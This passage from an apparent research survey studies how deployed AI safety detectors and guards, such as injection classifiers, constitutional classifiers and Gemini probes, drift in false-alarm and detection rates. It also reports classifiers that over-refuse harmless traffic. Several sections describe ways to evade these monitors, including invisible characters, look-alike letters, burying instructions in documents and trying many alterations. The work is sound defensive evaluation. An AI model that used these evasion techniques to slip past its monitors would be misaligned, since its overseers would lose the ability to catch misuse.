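At the default threshold, almost all the false alarms came from quotations and template reuse. Sol completed 93 of these 96 requests by a strict check, while Luna completed only 30. The classifier flagged all 96 of Sol's replies and 68 of Luna's. Switching to a model that follows instructions more faithfully can therefore raise the FPR even if users keep making the same requests. The mix of requests also affects the FPR, because plain acknowledgements caused no false alarms for either model. Half of the requests in this test asked for copying, and the share in real email may be very different.

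### The same cut-off in another language

A new user group usually brings new subjects as well as a new language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) isolated the effect of language by translating only the user's request and keeping everything else byte-identical. The test used 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo runs, 868 of them safe. At each step, a guard reads the request and the agent's history and decides whether to block the next tool call. The table gives changes from the English results, in percentage points, for six of the 19 guards.

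| Guard | FPR, German | FPR, Turkish | FPR, Amharic | Detection, German | Detection, Turkish | Detection, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +4.7 | +4.1 | +5.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +0.3 | +2.0 | +2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −3.1 | −4.3 | −7.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | −7.6 | −3.8 | −3.8 | −0.9 | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | −1.0 | −0.9 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
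| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.1 | +0.5 | not tested | −0.2 | −0.4 | not tested |

Open models of 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more safe steps, while every statistically significant drop in detection was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion. ShieldAgent, trained specifically to judge agents, raised fewer false alarms in every language. It also changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, so many individual verdicts can reverse even when the error rates change little.

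Frontier models' verdicts barely changed across languages, but stable verdicts don't always reflect good judgement. Gemini 3.8 Flash returned the same verdicts in every language and also when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the request, so at least on these steps, the request didn't affect its decisions.

Rewording the English requests changed verdicts less than translating them did. Under rewording, no general-purpose guard had a flip rate more than 1.4 points above its rate for a harmless change in spacing. The extra changes under translation occurred mainly at steps where the agent's notes restated the request in English, which suggests that the guards reacted to the mismatch between the two languages. They might behave differently in a deployment where the notes are in the user's language.

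A few requests account for most of the effect. Translating one request into Turkish raised the share of steps blocked by the guard TS-Guard from 12% to 92%. The benchmark contains only 58 distinct requests, and the published confidence intervals treat agent runs as independent even when they share a request, so they probably understate the uncertainty about new requests.

Much of the evidence on screened text in other languages covers only detection. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports that, in a test with 80,601 prompts, existing guardrails caught fewer unsafe prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages than in English, but its main measure leaves out false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one way false alarms could arise, in which a classifier may learn to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. Its developers designed their multilingual training data to remove that shortcut. An operator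 who calibrated the threshold only on English would not see the problem until people began sending text in other languages.

### The same detector months later

There is much less evidence on change over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose more than 25-fold, from 0.2% to 5.5%.

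Privacy restrictions prevented Piet and colleagues from testing on a provider's own traffic, so they reconstructed traffic from other sources. The harmless queries come from WildChat, and many of the jailbreaks come from archived copies of a website where users voted for the prompts that worked. They sampled those prompts in proportion to their votes each day, assuming that popular jailbreaks were also the most used. They included only general-purpose jailbreaks written by people, and no attacker in the data was trying to get past their detector.

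Other tests of drift are more artificial. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) mixes one family of attacks into ordinary traffic and raises its share steadily to 30%. Its 90 readings are all variations on a single composed stream, so they provide little evidence of how often real traffic changes in that way. There are few public measurements of how a fixed threshold's FPR changes over months of a provider's live traffic.

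An operator can watch for drift without labels by comparing recent scores with older ones. Leong tested a monitor that takes the last 100 or 200 scores and finds the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of a reference sample. It detected 86.8% of the shifts, and with windows of 100 scores, detection took about 40 inputs on average. But the shifts were drastic, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and Leong did not measure whether the classifiers became less accurate. An operator also can't tell from scores alone whether attacks have become more common or harmless users have started to write differently. The monitor's own alarm threshold also failed to transfer. On mixed production traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative traffic.

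## Do deployed detectors run at the error rates measured before release?

Live traffic arrives without labels, so an operator can count the inputs a detector flags but can't tell how many harmful ones it let through. The count gives the flag rate, which is the share of all inputs that raise an alarm. If a share π of the inputs is harmful, then

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

The operator knows the flag rate on the left side of the equation but none of the three quantities on the right. Harmful inputs can't contribute a negative number of alarms, though, so the FPR is still at most the flag rate divided by 1 − π.

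Suppose a detector flags 0.05% of a million exchanges, or 500, and 100 of the million are harmful. If it missed all 100, all 500 alarms were false and the FPR is 0.050%. If it caught all 100, 400 alarms were false and the FPR is 0.040%. The flag rate therefore fixes the FPR to within a hundredth of a percentage point, but the detection rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The operator doesn't need a good estimate of the harmful share π, because the FPR could be at most 0.056% even if a tenth of the traffic were harmful. The flag rate limits the detection rate only when harmful inputs outnumber alarms. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, 500 alarms could catch at most half of them.

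Reviewing the 500 flagged exchanges would show how many alarms were false. Measuring the detection rate would take much more reading. If the detector caught 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges, the other ten are among the 999,500 unflagged ones, and a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of those to find each miss.

A change in the flag rate can also come from a change in either the error rates or the share of inputs that are harmful. If the FPR stays at 0.04% and the detection rate at 90%, the flag rate still rises from 0.049% to 0.085% when the harmful share rises from 0.01% to 0.05%.

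### Anthropic's refusal rates on live traffic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published some of the few figures that compare a detector's error rates before and after release. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that screen the user's input and the model's output for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another model generates the training data, guided by a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted topics.

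The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to having designed the classifiers and chosen the thresholds for robustness to attack. To correct it, they greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and made the training data more varied. A system built this way to cover the same range of weapons as the prototype had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

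They report the threshold setting in more detail for a third version, which covers only chemical weapons. They chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits on false alarms:

- at most 0.5 percentage points added on WildChat conversations with several turns;
- at most 5% on single WildChat messages;
- at most 5 points added on OR-Bench, a collection with many harmless prompts that look harmful.

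On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is within all three limits. Because the limits were maximums, this is a weak test of whether a rate carries over. The increase amounts to only 19 conversations, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.6 points. It was larger for questions about chemistry, so chemists would have seen a bigger rise in refusals than the average user.

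In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison because they set thresholds to a stated rate. They rebuilt the earlier pair of classifiers and compared it with three newer systems. The first, an exchange classifier, reads the output together with the input. The second, a two-stage cascade, uses a classifier that takes little compute to flag exchanges and sends only those to a more accurate one. The third, the production system, is also a cascade, but its first stage is a probe on the main model's activations.

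| System | Rate set on WildChat | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |
| Production system | not stated | 0.050% |

None of the three deployed systems with a stated target error rate exceeded it in service. By contrast, most of the laboratory detectors calibrated on Dolly exceeded their 5% target on WildChat and ToxicChat. One plausible reason is that Anthropic calibrated on real users' messages from the start. Another is that few users bring up weapons, a narrow subject, so ordinary changes in traffic may rarely push a harmless message's score near the threshold. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the figures.

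The cascade's low refusal rate of 0.036% may also come partly from its staged design. On its own, the second stage would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in deployment it reads only the tenth or so of traffic that the first stage passes on. The whole cascade would therefore refuse at most 0.1% of WildChat, and possibly less, so some of the gap between 0.1% and 0.036% could have appeared on WildChat too.

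The live rates also come from different periods. Cunningham and colleagues measured the production system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the detector scored live traffic without blocking anything. The comparison of all four systems uses refusal rates from the first week after deployment. When a detector blocks messages, users may reword and resend them, which changes the traffic it is measured on.

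The reported rate fell from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the rebuilt earlier design ran at 0.073%, so most of that fall doesn't depend on the new architecture. The threshold, the training data and the list of restricted topics could all have contributed.

### What a low refusal rate leaves open

By the flag-rate equation, a refusal rate of 0.05% means the production system's FPR is at most about 0.05%, which is a strong result for its users. But we can infer almost nothing from the refusal rate about how much misuse the system catches. If live attacks also score lower than expected, a refusal rate below the calibration setting could even be a sign that the system is failing open.

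Anthropic tested detection separately by paying people to attack the systems. The attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production system. That figure counts successful strategies per attempt, so it isn't a detection rate. The attackers also worked on eight set questions rather than using the service as its users do.

The two stages of the production system also have separate operating points. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so out of a million exchanges it would escalate 55,000, and the system would refuse about 500 of those. If a new format doubled the probe's flag rate, it might mainly raise computing costs, because the second stage could still clear the extra exchanges. If the format lowered the probe's scores, some harmful exchanges would never reach the second stage. The refusal rate might barely change, so an operator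 would do better to track the escalation rate as well.

An overall rate can also hide differences between detectors. When thresholds were set to give the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the company's separate classifiers did.

The software around a detector can change the protection it gives without changing any score. During the test of the 2025 prototype, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens of output after the classifier had flagged it. One report looked like a jailbreak that worked on every question until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this error. A detection rate calculated from the classifier's verdicts would have counted those outputs as caught.

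Developers also choose which figures to publish. The 44% refusal rate appears in a paper that goes on to report a much lower one, and a company has little reason to write up a classifier it abandoned because it performed badly after release. Published rates are therefore likely to be better than those of detectors in general.

Test-set rates from the same company can also overstate false positives in typical use. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether probes and partly retrained models could detect requests about biological weapons with less compute. They expected the FPR on their harmless test set to be significantly higher than in typical use because the set included OR-Bench. They compared detectors by their average detection rate over FPRs from 0.1% to 10% because they found detection at any single FPR too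 noisy. The lowest FPR in that range is twice the refusal rate at which the production system later ran.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

A detector's designers sometimes know before release that live inputs will differ from the ones they used to set the threshold. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, faced this problem at Google DeepMind with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but training on such prompts would have been far more expensive, so they trained the probes and set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on long ones.

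The threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, rather than to meet a target false positive rate (FPR). False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, so lowering the threshold was worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of FPR raised the detection rate by more than ten points.

The weight given to missed attacks had a large effect on the operating point. With a weight of 1, the probe design that Kramár and colleagues eventually selected had a false positive rate of 0.21% on short coding prompts and detected 83.3% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, the rates were 0.7% and 91.4%. The researchers changed the weight because their first choice missed too many attacks.

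The long test prompts are short requests with whole code repositories added. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how five probes performed at thresholds set on short prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | FPR, short | FPR, long | Detection, short | Detection, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 86.3% | 0.9% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 12.1% |
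| Highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 88.6% | 98.3% |
| Highest single tokens (20 scorers) | 1.12% | 82.14% | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 91.4% | 97.0% |

The plain average fails because a 100-token attack is only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so its score barely changes the average. Attention weights give more influence to tokens that look relevant, but that was not enough to offset so much surrounding code.

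Taking the maximum score has the opposite problem, because each extra token is another chance for a false alarm, as with Prompt Guard's segments. The probe with 20 scorers added up each scorer's highest score for any token, and flagged four-fifths of the harmless long prompts.

When long prompts arrived, the plain-average probe would have lost almost all of its ability to detect attacks in them. There would have been no obvious sign of this, because its flag rate would have fallen only from about 1% to 0.5%.

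The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest window. One stray token is less likely to trigger it, but a short attack can still fill a window. Its FPR on long prompts was 1.23% (10 of 812), with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 2.3%. The test can't rule out that the rate was the same as on short prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well (FPR 1.17%, detection rate 98.7%), but its training took 22 times as much compute. In this case, changing how the probe combined its scores gave most of the benefit of training on long prompts.

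Multi-turn conversations remained difficult. The selected probe had an FPR of 11.5% on harmless security conversations written to resemble attacks that build up gradually, compared with 6.7% on similar single prompts. It caught 74% of the multi-turn attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted judge, caught 86% of them but had an FPR of 19.7%. The published rates for the harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 conversations and that the two detectors' false positives differed by about five.

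Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the cases it scored very high or very low, and Gemini classified the rest, about 8%. The combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The work informed the probes that Google deployed, but these error rates come from test sets, and the long prompts were synthetic. Prompts that real users assemble from documents, logs and earlier messages may score differently.

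### Breast screening after a change of period or equipment

Medicine has better records of how detectors perform in use, because doctors eventually find out who was ill. In breast screening, some AI systems score each mammogram, and women whose scores exceed a threshold are recalled for further tests. Few of the women screened have cancer, so most of the recall rate, like most of a flag rate, comes from false alarms.

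In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's system in Britain's National Health Service. Google researchers took part, so the test was not independent, but the paper reports a missed target in detail. In 2023, the system read mammograms at two London screening services without influencing anyone's care, using thresholds set on images from 2016.

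After about two weeks, the system's recall rates were 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, both above target. The first human readers at the two services had recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively. About 0.7% of the women at the first service had a cancer that screening detected. The system's FPR there must therefore have been between 10.7% and 11.4% by the flag-rate equation, however many of those cancers it caught.

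The detector's AUROC in service was 0.98, the same as on the older images under a comparable definition of cancer. This suggests that the scores had mainly shifted relative to the threshold, although the study in service included only 73 cancers and could have missed a small drop in ranking accuracy. After Kelly and colleagues reset the thresholds on the new data, the recall rates were 6.7% and 10%. Differences in the women screened in those weeks may explain part of the change. Over the same two periods, the human reader's rate rose from 3.8% to 4.7% at the first service and fell from 5.3% to 4.7% at the second. Kelly and colleagues point out that such weekly variation makes drift hard to detect when few women have cancer.

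The imaging equipment may also have contributed. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a shift of only 0.3 standard deviations would produce that difference. But the two machines imaged different women, so the comparison doesn't isolate the equipment's effect.

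In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) compared a single threshold for three devices with a separate threshold for each, using 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The 130 cancers were divided among the three devices, so the detection estimates for each device are imprecise.

A software update gives a cleaner comparison, because the screening programme stays the same while the images change. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer*, found that an AI system's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment. The retrospective study covered a regional UK programme from April 2016 to March 2019. Different women were screened before and after the upgrade, but a threefold rise is hard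 to attribute to that difference.

de Vries and colleagues concluded that each software version needed its own threshold. With separate thresholds, the system would have recalled 277 of 303 women whose cancers the programme detected (91.4%), and 47 of 138 whose cancers came to light between screening rounds (34.1%). A clinic could notice a tripled recall rate within weeks. Counting the cancers that appear between rounds can take up to three years, the usual interval between screenings in Britain.

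## How well do detectors hold up against text formatted to evade them?

In ordinary traffic, a detector's detection rate, like its FPR, is an average weighted by how common each format is. But an attacker can send every attack in the format the detector handles worst, so the operator can only count on the lowest detection rate among the formats the attacker can use.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks in plain text, 95% in Markdown, 90% in JSON and 40% in HTML. It catches an average of 80% of attacks when attackers pick one of these formats at random, but only 40% from an attacker who knows to use HTML. Raising the other three rates to 100% would lift the average to 85%, but the detector would still catch only 40% of the informed attacker's attempts.

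An attacker who can send the same attack in all four formats does even better. The four miss rates add up to 80%, so as many as 80% of attacks could get through in at least one format. If misses in different formats are independent, the figure is 68%. However, the failed attempts give the operator alarms to investigate.

Khan and Akhil P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, measured how much it helps an attacker to choose among many alterations of a text. They tested Laya, an open model that picks one option from a list, for example to sort support tickets. Laya isn't a harm detector, but like one, it turns untrusted text into a decision that software may act on without review. They altered texts to push Laya towards a wrong option. With a filter in front of a fine-tuned Laya, the average alteration succeeded on 18.3% of texts. An attacker who could try 34 alterations on each text and keep the best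 one succeeded on 84.2%. If the alterations had worked independently, at least one would have worked on almost every text, so some texts must have resisted most of them.

### Formatting that provokes false alarms

An opponent may also want a detector to flag harmless text, for example to get someone else's documents blocked or to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms until the operator raises the threshold. If such text reaches the calibration set, it can distort the threshold directly.

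Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of AI-written text. They set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on unedited human writing, then made the same edits to human and machine text. The table shows the results of inserting invisible characters, which don't change how the text looks to a reader.

| Detector | Detection, unedited | Detection, edited | FPR, edited |
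|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 95% | 98% |
| Binoculars | 74% | 80% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 6% | 2% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 23% | 0% | 0% |

The same edit made the log-likelihood detector err toward flagging text as machine-written and the RoBERTa classifier err toward passing it as human-written. Log-likelihood measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and the repeated invisible character is probably easy to predict, which would make any text look machine-written. Fast-DetectGPT separated unedited human and machine texts more accurately when Shill and Nandi ran it on a pair of larger Falcon models, but with those models it flagged 99.9% of the edited human documents.

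When Shill and Nandi edited both machine and human text, the AUROC of the log-likelihood detector fell from 0.752 to 0.576. When they edited only the machine text, it rose to 0.996, so the edit appeared to help detection. Most robustness tests edit only the harmful class and would have missed this problem. Detectors of machine text respond to style rather than meaning, so they may be more sensitive to stray characters than a detector of harmful requests.

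### Known obfuscations and hard harmless prompts

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven injection detectors, three that Shire and Kim trained and four that were already released. The test prompts included 405 attacks disguised by altered characters or spelling, and 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as questions about how prompt injection works. Of the harmless prompts, 872 came from public collections and 600 were written for the project. The table gives results at a threshold of 0.5, except for Llama Guard, whose results use its own verdict.

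| Detector | Detection, disguised attacks | FPR, public hard prompts | FPR, written hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (trained) | 98.7% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT (trained) | 98.8% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word frequencies (trained) | 96.5% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 90.6% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 97.0% | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 32.3% | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 48.4% | 23.7% | 9.7% |

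Disguising the attacks did little to lower detection rates. ProtectAI v2 caught a slightly larger share of disguised attacks than of attacks in the main test set (85.8%), and Prompt Guard 2 caught a slightly smaller share (36.9%). But the training data for the first three detectors included the same kinds of disguises, and nobody adjusted the attacks in response to the detectors. The high detection rates therefore don't measure how well the detectors would do against an attacker looking for new disguises.

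False alarms are the larger failure. DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts and 31.4% of the public hard ones. The hard prompts are a stress test, so the 31.4% doesn't estimate its false positive rate in normal use, but a company whose users discuss security could get many prompts like them.

Reformatting hard prompts seems to have made DeBERTa perform worse. It flagged 38.3% of the full hard set without reformatting. When Shire and Kim wrapped 333 of those prompts in JSON, it flagged 71.9%, and when they added a prefix resembling system instructions, it flagged 91.8%. They don't give the original rate for the 333 prompts alone, so the size of the increase is approximate.

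No threshold gave any of the three trained detectors both a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 10% on the public hard prompts and an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the main test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest average FPR was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-frequency detector and 27.7% for DistilBERT. One reason is that hard harmless prompts can score very high. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of them a score of at least 0.9.

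The result depends partly on the demanding F1 requirement and on a test set in which 53% of inputs are attacks. An operator willing to miss more attacks could set a threshold that produces fewer false positives. DistilBERT could keep its FPR on the whole hard set within 10% and still catch 78.9% of attacks, but only with a threshold chosen using the labels of those same hard prompts.

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a detector of AI-written text flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts at its default threshold. At a threshold of 0.9999, it flagged none of them but caught only 1.2% of machine text.

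### How confident a detector is when it misses

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) examined how many attacks were missed and what scores they received. The study set a threshold for each of three released injection classifiers at a 1% FPR on harmless prompts from a public collection, then kept it fixed. The study counts that collection as one of its five test conditions, or "shifts". Each cell of the table gives the FPR followed by the detection rate.

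| Test set | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts (source of threshold) | 1.0% / 45.2% | 1.0% / 46.8% | 1.0% / 16.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 1.3% / 86.4% | 16.6% / 99.0% | 19.6% / 91.7% |
| Documents with harmful content inserted | 39.7% / 35.0% | 14.5% / 78.3% | 2.7% / 10.0% |
| Documents with a task change inserted | 39.7% / 30.7% | 14.5% / 30.7% | 2.7% / 3.3% |
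| Harmless prompts with attack vocabulary | 46.0% / – | 19.2% / – | 13.0% / – |

Across the four attack sets, the larger Prompt Guard caught an average of 63.7% of attacks and ProtectAI v2 caught 49.3%, but each caught only 30.7% on its worst set. The detector with the better average would therefore offer no extra protection against an attacker trying to change a model's task inside a document. However, the sets differ in their attacks as well as their format, so not every attacker could switch to the one detected least often.

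In a controlled comparison, Biswas scored the same mildly worded instructions alone and inside documents. ProtectAI's average score fell from 0.52 for the instructions alone to 0.07 inside documents. Meaningless padding of the same length did not lower the score, so length did not cause the drop. All the documents came from one benchmark.

To describe the misses, Biswas defines severity as

S = the average of 1 − p over all missed attacks,

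where p is the detector's estimated probability that the input is an attack. If a detector misses two attacks with scores of 0.01 and 0.03, its severity is 0.98. Across the three classifiers and all the attack sets with at least ten misses, severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00, even though the share of attacks missed varied from 8% to 97%. An operator who sent only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore not catch these attacks, because their scores look like those of safe inputs.

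Part of this stability follows from how severity is defined. A missed attack scores below the threshold t, so its severity must exceed 1 − t, and the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028. For the larger Prompt Guard, severity had to be above 0.996 no matter which attacks it missed. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, two to thirty times lower than the thresholds. These scores are better evidence of confident misses than the severity figure alone.

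A low pooled calibration error can hide large errors on attacks. To calculate the pooled error, a researcher groups inputs by score, compares each group's average score with its actual share of attacks, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For the larger Prompt Guard on documents with harmful content, the pooled error was only 0.062, but the average score on the attacks alone fell 0.907 short of 1.

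The pooled figure was low because 778 of the 838 inputs were harmless. A useless detector that scored every input zero would have a pooled error of 60/838, or 0.072, on this test. If only 100 inputs in a million were attacks, its pooled error would be 0.0001.

The attack-only figure can also show a gap when a detector's scores are perfectly calibrated. If 70% of the inputs with a score of 0.7 are attacks, that score is perfectly calibrated, but the gap on those attacks is still 0.3. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks a detector catches, either. Prompt Guard's threshold was so low that it caught 78.3% of the attacks on which its gap was 0.907.

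Biswas also tested a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B. On documents with a task change, it caught only 19.5% of attacks at its frozen threshold, but its AUROC was 0.909 and its FPR was 0.1%, so the threshold was too strict. The three classifiers had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.63 on the same test, so a new threshold would help them little. When a language model rewrote 91 attacks as ordinary prose, the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, although the rewritten attacks also worked less often on the target model (15.4% versus 38.5%).

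### Converting text to a standard form

One defence that takes little computation is normalisation, which converts the input to a standard form before the detector scores it. It may delete invisible characters, replace look-alike letters from other alphabets and collapse repeated spaces. If two versions of a text become identical, a deterministic detector must give them the same score. Removing markup, which cut PIGuard's false alarms on README files, is a similar step.

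In Shill and Nandi's test, normalisation almost completely reversed the character edits. At the original thresholds, the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate on human text with invisible characters fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. For text with look-alike letters, the nine detectors recovered 86% to 104% of their original detection rates.

Converting text to NFKC, a normal form defined by the Unicode character standard, doesn't merge look-alike characters from different alphabets. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, look-alikes defeated the detector on 41% of texts both before and after this conversion. Using a table to map them to Latin letters cut this to 2%.

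A longer table of look-alikes can cause more false alarms. Shill and Nandi compared their table of 47 with Unicode's full list of 1,861. The full list reversed more of the hostile substitutions (98.0% versus 61.8%), but it also altered more unedited documents (15% versus 3%). It raised the FPR of four of the nine detectors on unedited human text, while the short table raised none. Shill and Nandi set the thresholds on unconverted text, so an operator who set them on converted text could avoid the extra false alarms, though this might reduce detection.

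Other languages need particular care because Cyrillic letters are normal in a Russian message and some invisible characters are part of standard Persian spelling. *Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, converts look-alike letters but leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. This reduced the share of changed predictions from 8.7% to 3.0% across six kinds of disguise, and look-alike letters no longer changed any predictions.

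Normalisation works best against edits its author expected. Khan and Akhil P wrote one filter using only some of their attack families and froze it before testing the rest. On the fine-tuned Laya, it cut the success of the sentence attacks it was built from by 72%, but cut the success of unfamiliar ones by only 27%. Unfamiliar character attacks still turned 23.7% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones, down from 34.9% without the filter. A second filter, written with knowledge of all the attack families, lowered that figure to 1.5%. The filters didn't change average accuracy on unaltered text, but they also didn't help against attacks that add large amounts of extra text.

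Normalising text with a character table cannot undo changes in wording. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms lowered the detection rate of Binoculars from 74% to 30%, and normalisation did not restore it. Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every document before scoring it. This lowered the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.95 to 0.81 even on unedited text, because the paraphraser replaced the style that the detector relied on. A harm detector might be less affected, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

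### Training on many formats

A developer can instead train the detector on copies of each example in many formats, keeping the example's label, so that format no longer helps predict the label. This can conflict with normalisation. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, normalises its input only when scoring, because normalising the training data removed the disguised examples it was supposed to learn from.

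To measure the benefit of training on altered examples, Khan and Akhil P trained one copy of Laya with 761 additional altered examples and a control copy with the same examples unaltered. Training on the altered examples reduced the success rate of attacks that inserted unfamiliar sentences from 33.4% to 3.4%. Training on one kind of inserted sentence also protected against other kinds, so the model had learned more than particular phrases.

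Training helped much less against character edits. For a group of unfamiliar character tricks and irrelevant filler text, it reduced the share of correct answers lost only from 25.4% to 20.2%. Training on character noise alone increased the loss caused by unfamiliar filler by 6.2 points. The informed filter removed nearly all the damage from character tricks, so normalisation and training are partly complementary.

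The average again understates what a persistent attacker can do. Against the model trained on all the altered families, the average unfamiliar alteration succeeded on about 5% of texts, but the best of 34 succeeded on 58%. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance (95% interval from a fall of 4.6 to a gain of 0.5). Because Laya chooses among options, this change in accuracy doesn't show how such training would affect a harm detector's false positive rate.

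Training on harmless examples can reduce false alarms, but here too the improvement may not extend to prompts from other sources. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts that resemble attacks to their training data. DeBERTa's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the hard prompts written for the project, but barely changed on those from public collections, going from 31.4% to 31.0%. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. The added prompts resembled the project's test prompts more closely than the public ones, and Shire and Kim did not test training examples matched to the public prompts. The extra data also slightly lowered F1 on medical, legal, financial and programming text, from 0.960 to 0.947.

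### Guarantees over a stated set of edits

If normalisation reverses an edit exactly, that edit cannot change the detector's verdict. Other methods extend this guarantee to edits that no lookup table can reverse. All these guarantees apply to the verdict on a single input, not to an error rate.

Erase-and-check, a method from 2023, guards against an attacker who appends text to a harmful request to disguise it. It removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d, and runs a detector on each version. It flags the input if the detector flags any version. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one version is the original request, so the detection rate can't be lower than the detector's rate on undisguised requests. That rate was 92% for one of the two original implementations and 99% for the other.

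The guarantee does not cover false alarms, and the procedure creates more chances for them. With d = 20, the detector scores 21 versions of every harmless message. If each version had an independent 1% chance of an alarm, the FPR would be 19%. The versions are nearly identical, so the true rate would probably be lower, but it could not be below the original 1%. An operator could restore the target FPR by setting the threshold based on the highest of each message's 21 scores. The guarantee would then apply to the detection rate at that higher threshold.

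Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. SmoothLLM, also from 2023, changes random characters in each copy of a prompt, generates a reply to each, and votes on whether the attack worked. If a change breaks the attack in each copy with probability a, the chance that it breaks in at least half of N copies is

Σ C(N, t) a^t (1 − a)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

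If a defence has a 70% chance of working on each randomly altered copy of a prompt, independently of the others, it has a 95% chance of working on at least half of ten copies. If the chance per copy is 30%, this falls to 15%. Voting across copies therefore strengthens a defence that usually works on one copy and weakens one that usually doesn't. A statistical certificate needs at least six copies even if they all agree, because with five the 95% confidence interval for the majority's true share extends below one half. The random changes can also worsen replies to harmless requests. A detector that scored altered copies would need a threshold set on altered copies.

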